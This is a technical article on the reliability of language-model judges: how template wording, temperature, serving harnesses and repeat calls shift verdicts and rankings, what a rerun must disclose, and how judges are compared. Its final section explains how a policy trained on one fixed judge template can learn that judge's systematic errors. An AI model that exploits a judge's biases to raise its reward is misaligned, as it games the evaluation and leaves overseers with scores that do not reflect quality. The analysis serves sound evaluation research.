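Suppose a judge compares a system with a baseline on 1,000 questions, with no ties, and the system wins 550. An evaluator then rewords the judge's prompt template, and 120 verdicts flip.

| | Balanced flips | Lopsided flips |
|---|---|---|
| Wins that became losses | 60 | 90 |
| Losses that became wins | 60 | 30 |
| Verdicts unchanged | 88% | 88% |
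| Win rate before | 55% | 55% |
| Win rate after | 55% | 49% |

The win rate can't change by more than the share of changed verdicts, and it may not change at all. If each of the 120 flips were equally likely to go either way, the change in win rate would have a standard deviation of √120/1,000, or 1.1 points. A fall of six points is more than five times that, so the new wording must have pushed verdicts mostly in one direction. A change of one or two points could be chance.

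A rewording changes how two systems rank only if it shifts their scores by amounts that differ by more than the gap between the scores. Suppose system A wins 55% of its comparisons with the baseline and system B wins 52%. If a rewording lowers both win rates by six points, A stays ahead. If it lowers A's by six points and B's by two, B leads by 50% to 49%.

### Similar averages from different verdicts

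Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured both the verdicts on individual items and the average score. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, at temperature zero and with each pair of answers shown in both orders. Yorke ran eight judge templates twice each, and the default a third time. Averaging the two orders gave a win, loss or tie for GPT-4.1 mini on each prompt, and the overall score ran from 0 to 100.

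The table compares three of the other templates with the default. The last column subtracts the average rerun disagreement of the two templates involved.

| Template | Change in overall score | Outcomes changed | Outcomes changed by rerunning this template | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% | – |
| Adds a description of the task as coding assistance | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
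| Puts accuracy first among the criteria | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Asks for the verdict alone, without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |

Rerunning the default template changed about a fifth of the outcomes but moved the overall score by only about a point, because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the outcome shifted towards GPT-4.1 mini on 56 prompts and towards o3-mini on 49. The accuracy-first template changed more outcomes than a rerun would, but it also left the score almost unchanged, so an evaluator who compared only the scores would have missed those changes.

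The template without reasoning changed the score and the outcomes, mostly by producing more ties. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, while only 4% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. This template also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

Outcomes changed most on prompts where the judge had little preference. Rerunning the default changed 43.4% of the outcomes on prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, and about 5% of those on prompts with the largest margins. Only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome in all 17 runs. The two models were nearly tied overall, so an evaluation of less evenly matched models would probably be more repeatable.

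### When does the ranking change?

A stable average doesn't guarantee a stable rank when many systems have similar scores. Yorke ranked GPT-4.1 mini against 27 other models, using Arena-Hard's scoring method and its published verdicts for those models. Across three runs of the same template, GPT-4.1 mini's rank moved from 11th to 7th and back to 11th, because several neighbouring models scored within about two points of each other. A team that changed the wording and saw a model rise four places would therefore need to rerun the old wording before drawing any conclusion.

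Some of this uncertainty comes from the benchmark's prompts rather than the judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ranked ten models on each of three benchmarks, rerunning each judge ten times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs in each ranking were too close to separate statistically. The main cause was the limited number of prompts, so a perfectly repeatable judge would have had the same problem.

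Two studies changed the judge's prompt and reranked the same systems, and both found little change. In *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research a topic and write a report, the researchers shortened and reordered the scoring criteria. On 30 tasks, the overall scores of four systems fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points, and their order stayed the same. The drops differed by at most 1.1 points, so the edit could not have reversed any two systems further apart than that. Four systems are too few to show what would happen in a ranking of many systems with close scores.

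*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) compared two prompts for judging search results. The choice of prompt had little effect on how closely the resulting rankings of search systems matched the reference rankings. But for the same judge, agreement on individual labels differed by up to 0.15 on a chance-corrected coefficient like kappa. The researchers suggest that the prompt changes how relevant a document must be to count as relevant. A stricter threshold lowers every system's score, so it can change many labels without changing the ranking much.

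Random variation can also change individual scores while barely affecting how well their averages rank the items. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), raising a judge's temperature from 0 to 1 increased the typical standard deviation of an item's score from 0.07 to 1.01, but the rank correlation between the items' average scores and their intended levels stayed near 0.88. However, the 30 items came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy, and each average used five scores. The order would be less stable with only one score per item or with items closer together in sycophancy.

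Kim and colleagues provide the best comparison with a repeat baseline. They compared individual scores on ordinary and reversed scales, and also ranked the systems by average score on each scale. They measured how closely two rankings matched using Kendall's τ. When there are no ties, τ is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so a τ of 0.82 means that about 9% of pairs switched order.

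The table gives τ for SummEval. The repeat figures follow from the ranking deficits in the paper.

| Judge | Ordinary against reversed scale | Ordinary scale against its repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.963 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.946 | 0.936 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.920 | 0.924 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.912 | 0.909 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.843 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.837 | 0.821 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.820 | 0.905 |

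For most judges, reversing the scale changed the ranking about as much as running the same prompt again. GPT-5.4's ranking was slightly closer to the original after the reversal than after a repeat. GPT-4o-mini is the main exception: the reversal reduced agreement with its original ranking by 0.085 more than a repeat did. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences. Gemma's individual scores were sensitive to the reversal, but its ranking hardly changed, so most of the shifts must have affected the systems similarly.

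The BiGGen Bench results look more dramatic but are weaker evidence, because the benchmark has only four systems and therefore six pairs. One swapped pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.667, the value for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini's τ was 0.286, but its repeat run reached only about 0.77. Five of the seven judges kept exactly the same order, and for the other two, the reversal changed which system came first.

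A large enough change to the judge's prompt can reverse an evaluation result. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 workshop paper, Zhu scored the same model outputs with successive versions of a judge prompt. On eight Gemini outputs judged by ChatGPT, the average score out of 10 was 0 with the original prompt, 8 with the second version and 10 with the third. The judge marked all eight outputs as breaking the required three-section structure under the original prompt, and none under the later versions.

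The three versions clearly applied different standards, though eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens. A team that updated the judge prompt between testing an old model and a new one could have mistaken the prompt's effect for a large improvement in the model. Zhu recommends keeping the prompt version fixed and never pooling scores from different versions.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

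Setting the temperature to zero can, at best, make a judge give the same verdict each time it receives the same prompt. Two differently worded judges can still disagree, because the template can still influence each verdict. In the cooling experiment described earlier, that influence was larger at temperature zero.

Even then, hosted models do not always give the same output for the same input. Computers round the numbers they store, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A cloud service processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the program picks. *Pinned and Still Unstable* suggests this cause, among others, but does not test it.

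Judges differ greatly in how much their verdicts change across reruns. In that study, all four judges ran at temperature zero and their reported versions stayed constant. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts across reruns, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Gemini ranked the same group of models at the top in all ten reruns, whatever the size of the group. The two Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between reruns.

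A judge's consistency also depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) repeated the marking of 1,151 physics questions five times at temperature zero. Depending on the prompt's contents, 89% to 93% of the questions got the same mark every time, and most of the rest varied by one mark. When the judge marked essays, no script got identical marks in every run.

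A judge that writes its reasoning before its verdict has more chances to diverge, because one changed word can lead to different reasoning and then a different verdict. Yorke's results fit this explanation. Rerunning the four templates that asked for reasoning changed 18% to 21% of outcomes, compared with 2% to 7% for the four that asked only for a label.

In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) also found that, at a temperature of 0.01, two judges were less consistent with step-by-step prompts than with direct ones in all 12 comparisons. The largest drop in consistency, from 0.94 to 0.83, came when Qwen3-Next graded single answers to difficult exam questions. With the step-by-step prompt, 17% of its replies on these questions were invalid, which may explain part of the drop.

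This variation can affect the result of a safety evaluation that has a pass mark. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, the open-source evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its judge without setting a temperature or a random seed, so the provider used its default temperature of 1. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on some items near the pass mark disagreed up to about half the time.

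Tamba then set the temperature to zero and, in one condition, restricted the judge to the most likely token at each step. The verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs. These rates apply to borderline items and would be much lower across a whole test, but borderline items are the ones that can decide whether a model passes.

According to Tamba, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic grading for programming notebooks, the GPT-5 models required a temperature of at least 1. Over five runs, GPT-5 gave only 13% of the 23 students the same score every time, and one student's score varied by 5 points. GPT-4.1, which allowed temperature zero, gave 65% of students the same score every time, and no student's score varied by more than one point. The models differ in more than temperature,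 so temperature alone does not explain the gap.

Lowering the temperature doesn't always make a judge more consistent either. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) ran five judges ten times each on answers from a company's chatbot. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made the GPT and Gemini judges more consistent but had little effect on the Claude judges. Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied slightly more at 0 than at 1.

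### The same model through a different route

The software between the evaluator and the model can affect repeat agreement as much as the temperature does. When Bellibatlu and colleagues moved Claude Haiku 4.5 from direct calls to the agent harness described earlier, the model's agreement with itself fell on all four tasks. On coherence, identical requests produced different ratings for nearly a third of the summaries.

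| Repeat agreement | Direct call | Agent harness |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.998 | 0.684 |
| Relevance | 0.990 | 0.829 |
| Preference | 0.965 | 0.881 |
| Factuality | 1.000 | 0.910 |

Missing or unreadable answers do not explain the fall, since the researchers confirmed that every batch came back complete and every answer parsed. They also confirmed that the repeated prompts were byte-identical. Later Sonnet and Opus models, run through the same harness, also repeated their ratings much less often on coherence (0.616 and 0.848) than on factuality (0.970 and 0.990). The harness therefore seems to matter most when a rating is borderline. The experiment can't separate the effect of uncontrolled temperature from the effect of rating items in batches of fifty.

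A second team that had only the model's name and the template could choose either route. It might then blame its wording for a mismatch that the harness caused.

### How many repeats give a stable verdict?

Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how many calls it takes to settle a verdict. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers 50 times at temperature 1. The flip rate, the share of trials that disagreed with the most common verdict for a question, averaged 13.6%. The answers were close in quality and appeared in random order, so the rate includes some position bias and is probably higher than in an ordinary evaluation.

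The flip rate is lower than the rate at which two runs disagree. If 13.6% of trials on a question go against the majority and there are no ties, two trials disagree with probability

2 × 0.136 × 0.864 = 0.235

In the study, 14 questions had an average flip rate of 2.9%, and the other 15 averaged 23.6%. Applying the formula to each group separately lowers the expected disagreement between two runs to about 21%. Yagubyan estimates that a 100-question benchmark would have about 14 "incorrect" outcomes per run, but "incorrect" here means different from the judge's own majority verdict, which could itself be wrong. Two such runs could differ on as many as 21 questions.

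On average, it took a majority vote of 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, three trials would be enough, because the majority would match with probability

0.864³ + 3 × 0.864² × 0.136 = 0.95

The close questions need the extra trials. If a judge prefers one answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 trials will pick that answer only about 75% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, three trials were enough for the easy questions, while 50 were too few for the hard ones. An evaluator can save calls by running a few trials on every question and adding more only where the first few disagree.

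Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one question still had a flip rate of 50%. Both judges come from OpenAI and the study had only 29 questions, so the figure of 11 is not a general rule.

### What another team needs for a rerun

The formula from the first section, v = P(M_d(T(x, o))), lists everything that has to match for a second team to obtain the same verdicts. The team also needs to know how the original evaluators turned verdicts into a score and how repeatable the verdicts were.

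| What to disclose | Why a rerun could fail without it |
|---|---|
| The judged answers and the rendered prompt, meaning the full text the judge received, with all slots filled | A template alone does not show text that a harness added or how the program inserted the answers |
| Exact model version and route | The same model repeated itself far less often through a harness |
| Order policy | With one fixed order, position bias can favour the same system throughout |
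| Decoding settings, including defaults, reasoning effort and token limit | An unset temperature may be 1, and a short limit can cut off the verdict |
| Parser | Two programs can read different verdicts from the same reply |
| Rules for ties, invalid replies and scoring | Each rule can change a win rate without changing any reply |
| Repeat agreement | Without it, nobody can tell how close a successful rerun should be |

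Scoring rules are easy to overlook. In Arena-Hard, a clear win counts three times as much as a narrow one, and a tie counts half as much as a narrow win. A team that weighted all wins equally could get a different score from the same replies.

The second team can use repeat agreement as a target. Yorke's default template reproduced its own outcomes on about 79% of prompts, so a team that matched 79% would have done as well as Yorke's own rerun. A match of 58%, the figure for the template without reasoning, would suggest a real difference in the set-up. Yorke recommends measuring repeat agreement separately for each template, since rerun disagreement ranged from 2.0% to 21.2%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* proposes at least five reruns per judge, with a confidence interval for the flip rate.

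Some recent studies disclose nearly all of this. Yorke gives a dated model version, the temperature, the order policy and the parsing rule, and publishes the code and every raw reply. The parsing rule failed on only four of 17,000 replies. Bellibatlu and colleagues publish their templates and decision logs.

Other studies have gaps that make them harder to repeat. Kim and colleagues do not print the reversed wording that their main comparison depends on. *Pinned and Still Unstable* requested its judges by general model names instead of dated versions, although the service reported the same version throughout. Lau used private company data, so no outside team can repeat the study on the same answers.

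These studies all examine judge reliability, so their authors have more reason than most to document the judge. Researchers running ordinary evaluations probably disclose less. *Position* (2025), which argues that safety evaluations of language models lack robustness, describes their settings as unstandardised and often poorly communicated. Researchers must then spend considerable effort reconstructing an earlier set-up before they can compare anything with it.

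A benchmark's name may not identify the judge. The Arena-Hard documentation that Yorke used lists Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative. Yorke used the GPT-4.1 set-up with Arena-Hard's own scoring and got 48.0% for GPT-4.1 mini, close to the published 48.6%. That reproduces the average, but it doesn't show that the individual verdicts matched.

Even a fully disclosed evaluation can't be rerun with the same judge once that model has been withdrawn. *Pinned and Still Unstable* was meant to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the cloud service withdrew the older one during the study. If the team that ran the evaluation has published the judge's raw replies, others can still check the parser, apply a different tie rule and recalculate the score without calling the model again.

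## Can two judges be compared on one template?

A test on one template shows which model judges better with that template, but another template may reverse the ranking. For this reason, Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, treat a model and its template together as the judge. Yagubyan does the same in *The Coin Flip Judge?*.

In this invented example, two models judge the same items with two templates.

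| Accuracy | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 82% | 76% | 79% |
| Model Y | 79% | 81% | 80% |

The accuracy of model m with template t can be split into four parts:

S_mt = μ + a_m + b_t + c_mt

Here μ is the overall average, a_m is the model's general strength, b_t is the template's effect on all models alike, and c_mt is how well this model suits this template. If X and Y receive the same template, μ and b_t cancel, and X's lead is

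(a_X − a_Y) + (c_Xt − c_Yt)

A bad template therefore doesn't distort the comparison if it hurts both models equally. In the example, X is 1 point worse than Y on average, but it leads by 3 points on template 1 because that template suits it 4 points better than it suits Y.

### The same template or the best template for each

Giving both models the same template measures how well each works with that template. An evaluator who wants to replace the model in an existing pipeline without changing the prompt needs this comparison.

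Giving each model its best template measures how well it can do once someone has tuned a prompt for it. In the example, X then leads 82% to 81%. The result depends on how many templates the evaluator tried for each model. The evaluator also has to choose the templates on one set of items and compare the models on another. Otherwise, if ten templates were equally good and their measured accuracies had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the ten would look about 1.5 points better than it was.

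Fine-tuned judges are each trained on one template, so researchers must choose between comparing them on their own templates and comparing them on a shared one. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) tested four such judges, JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, on their own templates, with as few changes as possible. Prometheus requires a scoring rubric, so the researchers had to write one for each benchmark. Using its own template tests each judge as its developers intended, but any difference between two judges could come from the templates. A shared template removes that possibility but puts a judge at a disadvantage if it is unlike the judge's training prompts. For example, JudgeLM has difficulty with prompts that add a reference answer, as described earlier. Zhu and colleagues call this format bias and say that it limits the judge's use in other domains.

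### Does the model or the template matter more?

In 2024, Wei and colleagues tested a range of LLM judges and prompt templates on two sets of human preferences, one for summaries and one for helpful replies. They found that the template significantly affected the judges' performance and that the judges' agreement with people was mediocre.

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, combined 25 open models with 15 judging methods and measured their accuracy on four datasets of human preferences. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. The study also tested the templates from three popular benchmarks and a simple one from LLMBar.

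| Template | Average of 25 open models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 66.2% | 85.7% | 19.5 points |
| Arena-Hard | 64.8% | 83.0% | 18.2 points |
| WildBench | 64.0% | 82.2% | 18.2 points |
| AlpacaEval | 59.4% | 81.1% | 21.7 points |

Changing the template changed the open models' average accuracy by up to 6.8 points and GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 4.6. Changing the model made a much larger difference. With the LLMBar template, the open models' accuracy ranged from 49.6% for Gemma-2B to 84.5% for Llama-3.1-405B. The models ranked in much the same order under all 15 methods, and Liu and colleagues conclude that one method is probably enough to rank them.

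That conclusion suits a comparison of all the models, where the best and worst are 35 points apart, but it is less reassuring for an evaluator choosing among the best. With the LLMBar template, the top seven models were within 3.7 points of each other, which is less than the gap between GPT-4o's best and worst templates. If one paper tested GPT-4o with AlpacaEval's template and another tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with LLMBar's, Claude would appear to be ahead, 82.0% to 81.1%. When both use the LLMBar template, GPT-4o leads by 3.7 points.

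The results also contain a clear case of templates suiting different models. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the three benchmark templates finished in opposite orders.

| Accuracy on adversarial pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 open models | 46.2% | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.8% | 75.5% | 70.2% |

The open models' averages are below the 50% expected from guessing, so these models tended to choose the wrong answer. AlpacaEval's template may have raised their average only by making their choices more random.

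The best template also depended on the data. LLMBar's template gave GPT-4o its best result on the adversarial pairs (84.5%) and its worst on MT-Bench (79.8%, against 83.2% to 84.0% with the other three). PrePair, a method in which the model analyses each answer separately before comparing them, had the highest average accuracy across the 25 models, but it ranked seventh when Liu and colleagues paired each method with the model that suited it best.

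These templates differ in content and procedure as well as phrasing, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a light rewording would change a comparison of current judges.

### Small edits and close rankings

Even relabelling a rating scale can change which of two similar judges ranks higher. Li and colleagues' study of scoring bias contains an example, although they don't discuss it. The table gives each judge's rank correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench under three versions of the scale.

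| Scale labels | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.567 | 0.542 | 0.534 |
| Letters E to A | 0.563 | 0.535 | 0.541 |
| Roman numerals | 0.575 | 0.514 | 0.518 |

GPT-4o ranks first throughout, while Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 swap places. The gaps between those two are below 0.01 and have no confidence intervals, so it would be safer to call them tied than to conclude that the labels change which is better. GPT-4o's lead over Qwen3-32B changes more clearly, rising from 0.025 to 0.061 with Roman numerals.

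*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) offers some evidence that the choice of judges can stay largely the same under a new prompt. Its system predicts how reliable each judge will be on an item and uses those predictions to pick a small jury. A different prompt changed about 30% of the scores by one point, but agreement with human scores and the membership of the juries stayed largely the same. Half of the predicted reliabilities changed by less than 0.1, so the other half changed by at least that much, which could matter when two judges are close.

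Many comparisons still use a single prompt. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight judges rate 1,600 news summaries with one prompting set-up. They warn that other prompting strategies may give different results. Their statistical model estimates how strict each judge is, but with only one prompt it cannot separate a judge's own strictness from its reaction to the wording.

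A benchmark's name doesn't always identify the template either. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) took three judge templates from JudgeBench alone: a plain one, Arena-Hard's and one from Google's Vertex service. They also found that a judge's resistance to manipulation varies with the template and the model. A RewardBench score should also be reported with its template, since reversing the rating scale changed Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on that benchmark.

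### Comparing judges on stability

An evaluator who cares about both a judge's stability and its accuracy needs to test them separately. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, compared seven judges by measuring their consistency across prompts separately from their agreement with people. Stability itself has several parts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that high repeat agreement often hides severe position bias, so ranking judges on one can mislead an evaluator about the other. Repeat agreement also depends on the template. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, switching between two prompts changed the flip rate by an average of 13.4 points.

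Random variation can make one judge look less accurate than another. Wei and colleagues correct for it by assuming that chance reverses a judge's verdict with probability q. If z is the observed accuracy, the accuracy without those reversals is

x = (z − q) / (1 − 2q)

A judge with an observed accuracy of 77% and a q of 0.05 has the same corrected accuracy, 80%, as a judge with an observed accuracy of 74% and a q of 0.10. An evaluator who makes one call per item does get verdicts that are 3 points less accurate from the second judge, but that gap comes entirely from the second judge's greater randomness.

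In the layout test by Feng and colleagues, the same problem made Qwen look more sensitive to the template than Gemma, but in the corrected estimates Gemma is more sensitive. With six templates and four calls per combination, the naive estimate of the prompt component is too high by 5/48 of the call component. The second row below is calculated from the published estimates.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-27B |
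|---|---|---|
| Naive prompt estimate | 0.0251 | 0.0193 |
| Excess from random variation | 0.0199 | 0.0016 |
| Corrected prompt component | 0.0052 | 0.0177 |

The excesses imply a call component of about 0.19 for Qwen and 0.015 for Gemma, so Qwen's verdicts varied far more between identical calls.

The reversal is more certain for the items tested than for new ones. The corrected difference, Qwen minus Gemma, is −0.0125. For these 50 items and six templates, the 95% interval is −0.0207 to −0.0044, so the randomness of the calls is unlikely to explain the difference. An interval that also reflects the choice of items is −0.0256 to 0.0005, which just includes zero, so there is some doubt about whether Gemma would be the more sensitive judge on a new set of items.

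Correcting for noise also changed the rankings when Feng and colleagues compared five models using 24 reworded templates and two calls per combination. On 40 LLMBar items, the correction lowered Qwen's estimated sensitivity from 0.0718 to 0.0065, so about nine-tenths of its apparent sensitivity was noise.

### Are larger judges steadier?

Evaluators could do much less testing if a judge's size predicted its stability, but two studies disagree on whether it does. Li and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable judges tend to be more stable, while Bellibatlu and colleagues found in *JudgeSense* that size did not predict stability among three Qwen3 models. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure stability.

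| Task | Paraphrase agreement, 8B | 14B | 32B | Corrected score, 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.852 | 0.888 | 0.952 | −0.060 | −0.042 | −0.044 |
| Coherence | 0.560 | 0.576 | 0.704 | – | – | −0.272 |
| Relevance | 0.870 | 0.932 | 0.952 | −0.032 | −0.004 | −0.036 |
| Preference | 0.769 | 0.869 | 0.954 | – | −0.050 | −0.027 |

A dash marks a repeat agreement below 0.90, the benchmark's cut-off. Only two tasks have all three corrected scores, and the loss doesn't shrink steadily with model size on either one. On relevance, the mid-sized model lost the least.

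But paraphrase agreement, before correction, rises with model size on all four tasks. Repeat agreement also rises, for example from 0.728 to 0.780 to 0.976 on coherence. The larger models' verdicts were therefore more reproducible under rewording, at least partly because they varied less between identical calls. The corrected scores may also make the smaller models look less sensitive to wording than they are, because a judge whose verdicts already vary between identical calls has less agreement to lose.

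Li and colleagues did not correct for random variation between runs. When they reordered or relabelled the scale, Qwen3-32B changed fewer scores than Qwen3-8B in 13 of 16 comparisons. The largest gap on BiGGen Bench was 17.6 points, with the levels listed from 5 to 1. In the *JudgeSense* coherence test, Qwen3-8B failed to repeat its rating on 27% of summaries and Qwen3-32B on 2%. If the two models were about as repeatable on BiGGen Bench as in that test, random variation could account for the whole gap. Both results would then be compatible: a larger Qwen3 model is a safer choice for an evaluator who makes one call per item, but there is little evidence that wording itself affects it less.

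Model size is a weaker guide to stability across model families, even without correction. On Vicuna Bench, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) changed more scores than Mistral-Small (24 billion) under all four edits to the scale. Newer models were not clearly more stable in *JudgeSense* either. Among the 16 judges with usable results on every task, the newest Gemini model was the most stable, but Llama 4 Scout, also a recent model, was the least.

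A judge's stability on one task also doesn't reliably predict its stability on another. Magistral Small had the largest corrected loss of any judge on factuality (0.140) but the fifth smallest of 19 on coherence (0.124). The most and least stable judges differed by 0.270 on coherence and by 0.122 to 0.131 on the other tasks. The gap between a single judge's best and worst tasks had a median of 0.146 and ranged from 0.026 for Mistral Small to 0.274 for Llama 3 8B.

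Bellibatlu and colleagues retracted the first version's claim about task and judge because they consider the two kinds of spread comparable. The three related judges in that version had a spread of only 0.014 within one task. But the new comparison makes the spread between judges look relatively larger, because the gap between the highest and lowest of about 20 values is normally wider than the gap for four values, by a factor of about 1.8 if the values follow a normal distribution. The task could therefore still matter more than the judge.

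### Does a 3-point lead survive a change of template?

Suppose model X beats model Y by 3 points on 1,000 items with one template. X alone is right on 9% of the items, and Y alone is right on 6%. The standard error that comes from the choice of items is

√((0.15 − 0.03²) / 1,000) = 0.0122

or 1.22 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points, so X is probably the better judge with this template.

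A claim about templates in general has to account for how much one judge's lead over another varies between templates. *AgentJudgeBench* warns users to expect minor changes in wording to shift alignment by 1 to 5 points. Such a shift could erase a 3-point lead if it affected only one of the models, but would not change the lead if it affected both equally. Comparisons should therefore measure the standard deviation of the lead, not of each model's score.

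GPT-4o's lead in the *REIFE* results gives a rough value. Its four leads over the open models' average have a standard deviation of 1.65 points. Two individual models might vary more, because averaging over 25 models smooths out their separate reactions to a template. If 1.65 is correct, the standard error of a lead averaged over K randomly chosen templates is about

√(1.65²/K + 1.22²)

The table assumes that the average lead stays at 3 points as the evaluator adds templates.

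| Claim | Templates tested | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is better with this template | 1 | 1.22 | 0.6 to 5.4 |
| X is better across templates | 1 | 2.05 | −1.0 to 7.0 |
| X is better across templates | 4 | 1.47 | 0.1 to 5.9 |
| X is better across templates | 8 | 1.35 | 0.3 to 5.7 |

The lead is enough to choose X for a pipeline with a fixed prompt, but the evaluator would need to test at least four templates to call X the better judge across templates. One template would be enough if the standard deviation of the lead across templates were below about 0.9 points, but 11 would be needed if it were 3 points.

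## What happens when one fixed template supplies the training reward?

A policy trained on a judge's scores learns whatever raises those scores, including the judge's mistakes. Several 2026 experiments show this. It is much less certain whether policies also learn mistakes specific to one wording of the judge's prompt, because hardly anyone has tested it directly.

### Two routes from judge to policy

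Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used both of the common ways to train on a judge's verdicts. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and RLHF is the same with human feedback.)

One way is to collect preference labels. The judge compares pairs of answers before reinforcement learning starts, and a separate network called a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher number r, by minimising

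−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards answers with a high r. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a reward model.

The other way is to have the judge score the policy's answers directly during training. Lee and colleagues asked the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability it gave each, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. On a summarising task, human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained this way to those from a policy trained with a reward model in 60% of comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model goes out of date because it learned from answers written before the policy's training.

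In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a judge used the same prompt to directly score 76,800 answers in each training run.

### An error that repeated calls do not remove

The score that template T gives to answer y can be written as

score = q(y) + b_T(y) + ε

where q is the quality of the answer, b_T is the error this judge makes on it with this template, and ε is random variation between calls. Averaging n calls divides the variance of ε by n but leaves b_T as it was. The same happens over a training run. Random variation favours different answers each time, so its effects largely cancel, while b_T favours the same kind of answer at every step. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias" for this reason.

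Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question. Answer quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and template error has a standard deviation of 0.5, both independent and normally distributed. With call noise averaged out, the top-scoring answer will beat the mean score by 1.59 points on average, of which about 1.27 are quality and 0.32 are template error. Scoring that answer again with the same template would give the same lead, but a template with unrelated errors would give a lead of only 1.27 on average.

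Testing a trained policy on new questions does not show whether it has exploited the judge's errors if the judge and template stay the same. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) validated its policy this way. The test is good evidence that the gains carry over to new questions, but an exploited error would carry over too. The researchers acknowledge that they had no human or cross-judge check.

A policy can learn only the part of b_T that correlates with a repeatable feature of the answers, such as length, tone or layout. If a rewording raises some scores and lowers others in a way unrelated to any such feature, the policy has nothing to learn from the error, which behaves like noise over many answers.

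Second, b_T includes mistakes the judge would make with any template. It can be split into

b_T(y) = m(y) + t(y)

where m is the judge's error averaged over templates and t is what this wording adds. An exploit based on m will survive a new template, while one based on t will not.

### Which changes in score affect training

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's reward r is compared with the rest of its group:

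advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows how changes in the judge's scores affect a group of three answers.

| Scores of the three answers | Advantages | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8 | −1, 0, 1 | – |
| 7, 8, 9 | −1, 0, 1 | Every score rose by a point |
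| 5, 7, 9 | −1, 0, 1 | The gaps doubled |
| 7, 6, 8 | 0, −1, 1 | Two answers swapped scores |
| 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0 | The judge saw no difference |
| 7, 7, 7.1 | −0.58, −0.58, 1.15 | The judge saw a tiny difference |

A template that raises every answer's score by one point has no effect here. It can even raise scores on some questions and lower them on others, as long as all answers to the same question shift by the same amount. But a template that reverses the ranking of two answers to the same question does change what the policy learns.

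The last row is the most worrying. When the other scores are equal, dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference of 0.1 count as much as a large one. If a template added a tenth of a point to any answer with a closing summary, the effect would barely show in a benchmark average, but it would determine the whole reward among answers of equal quality.

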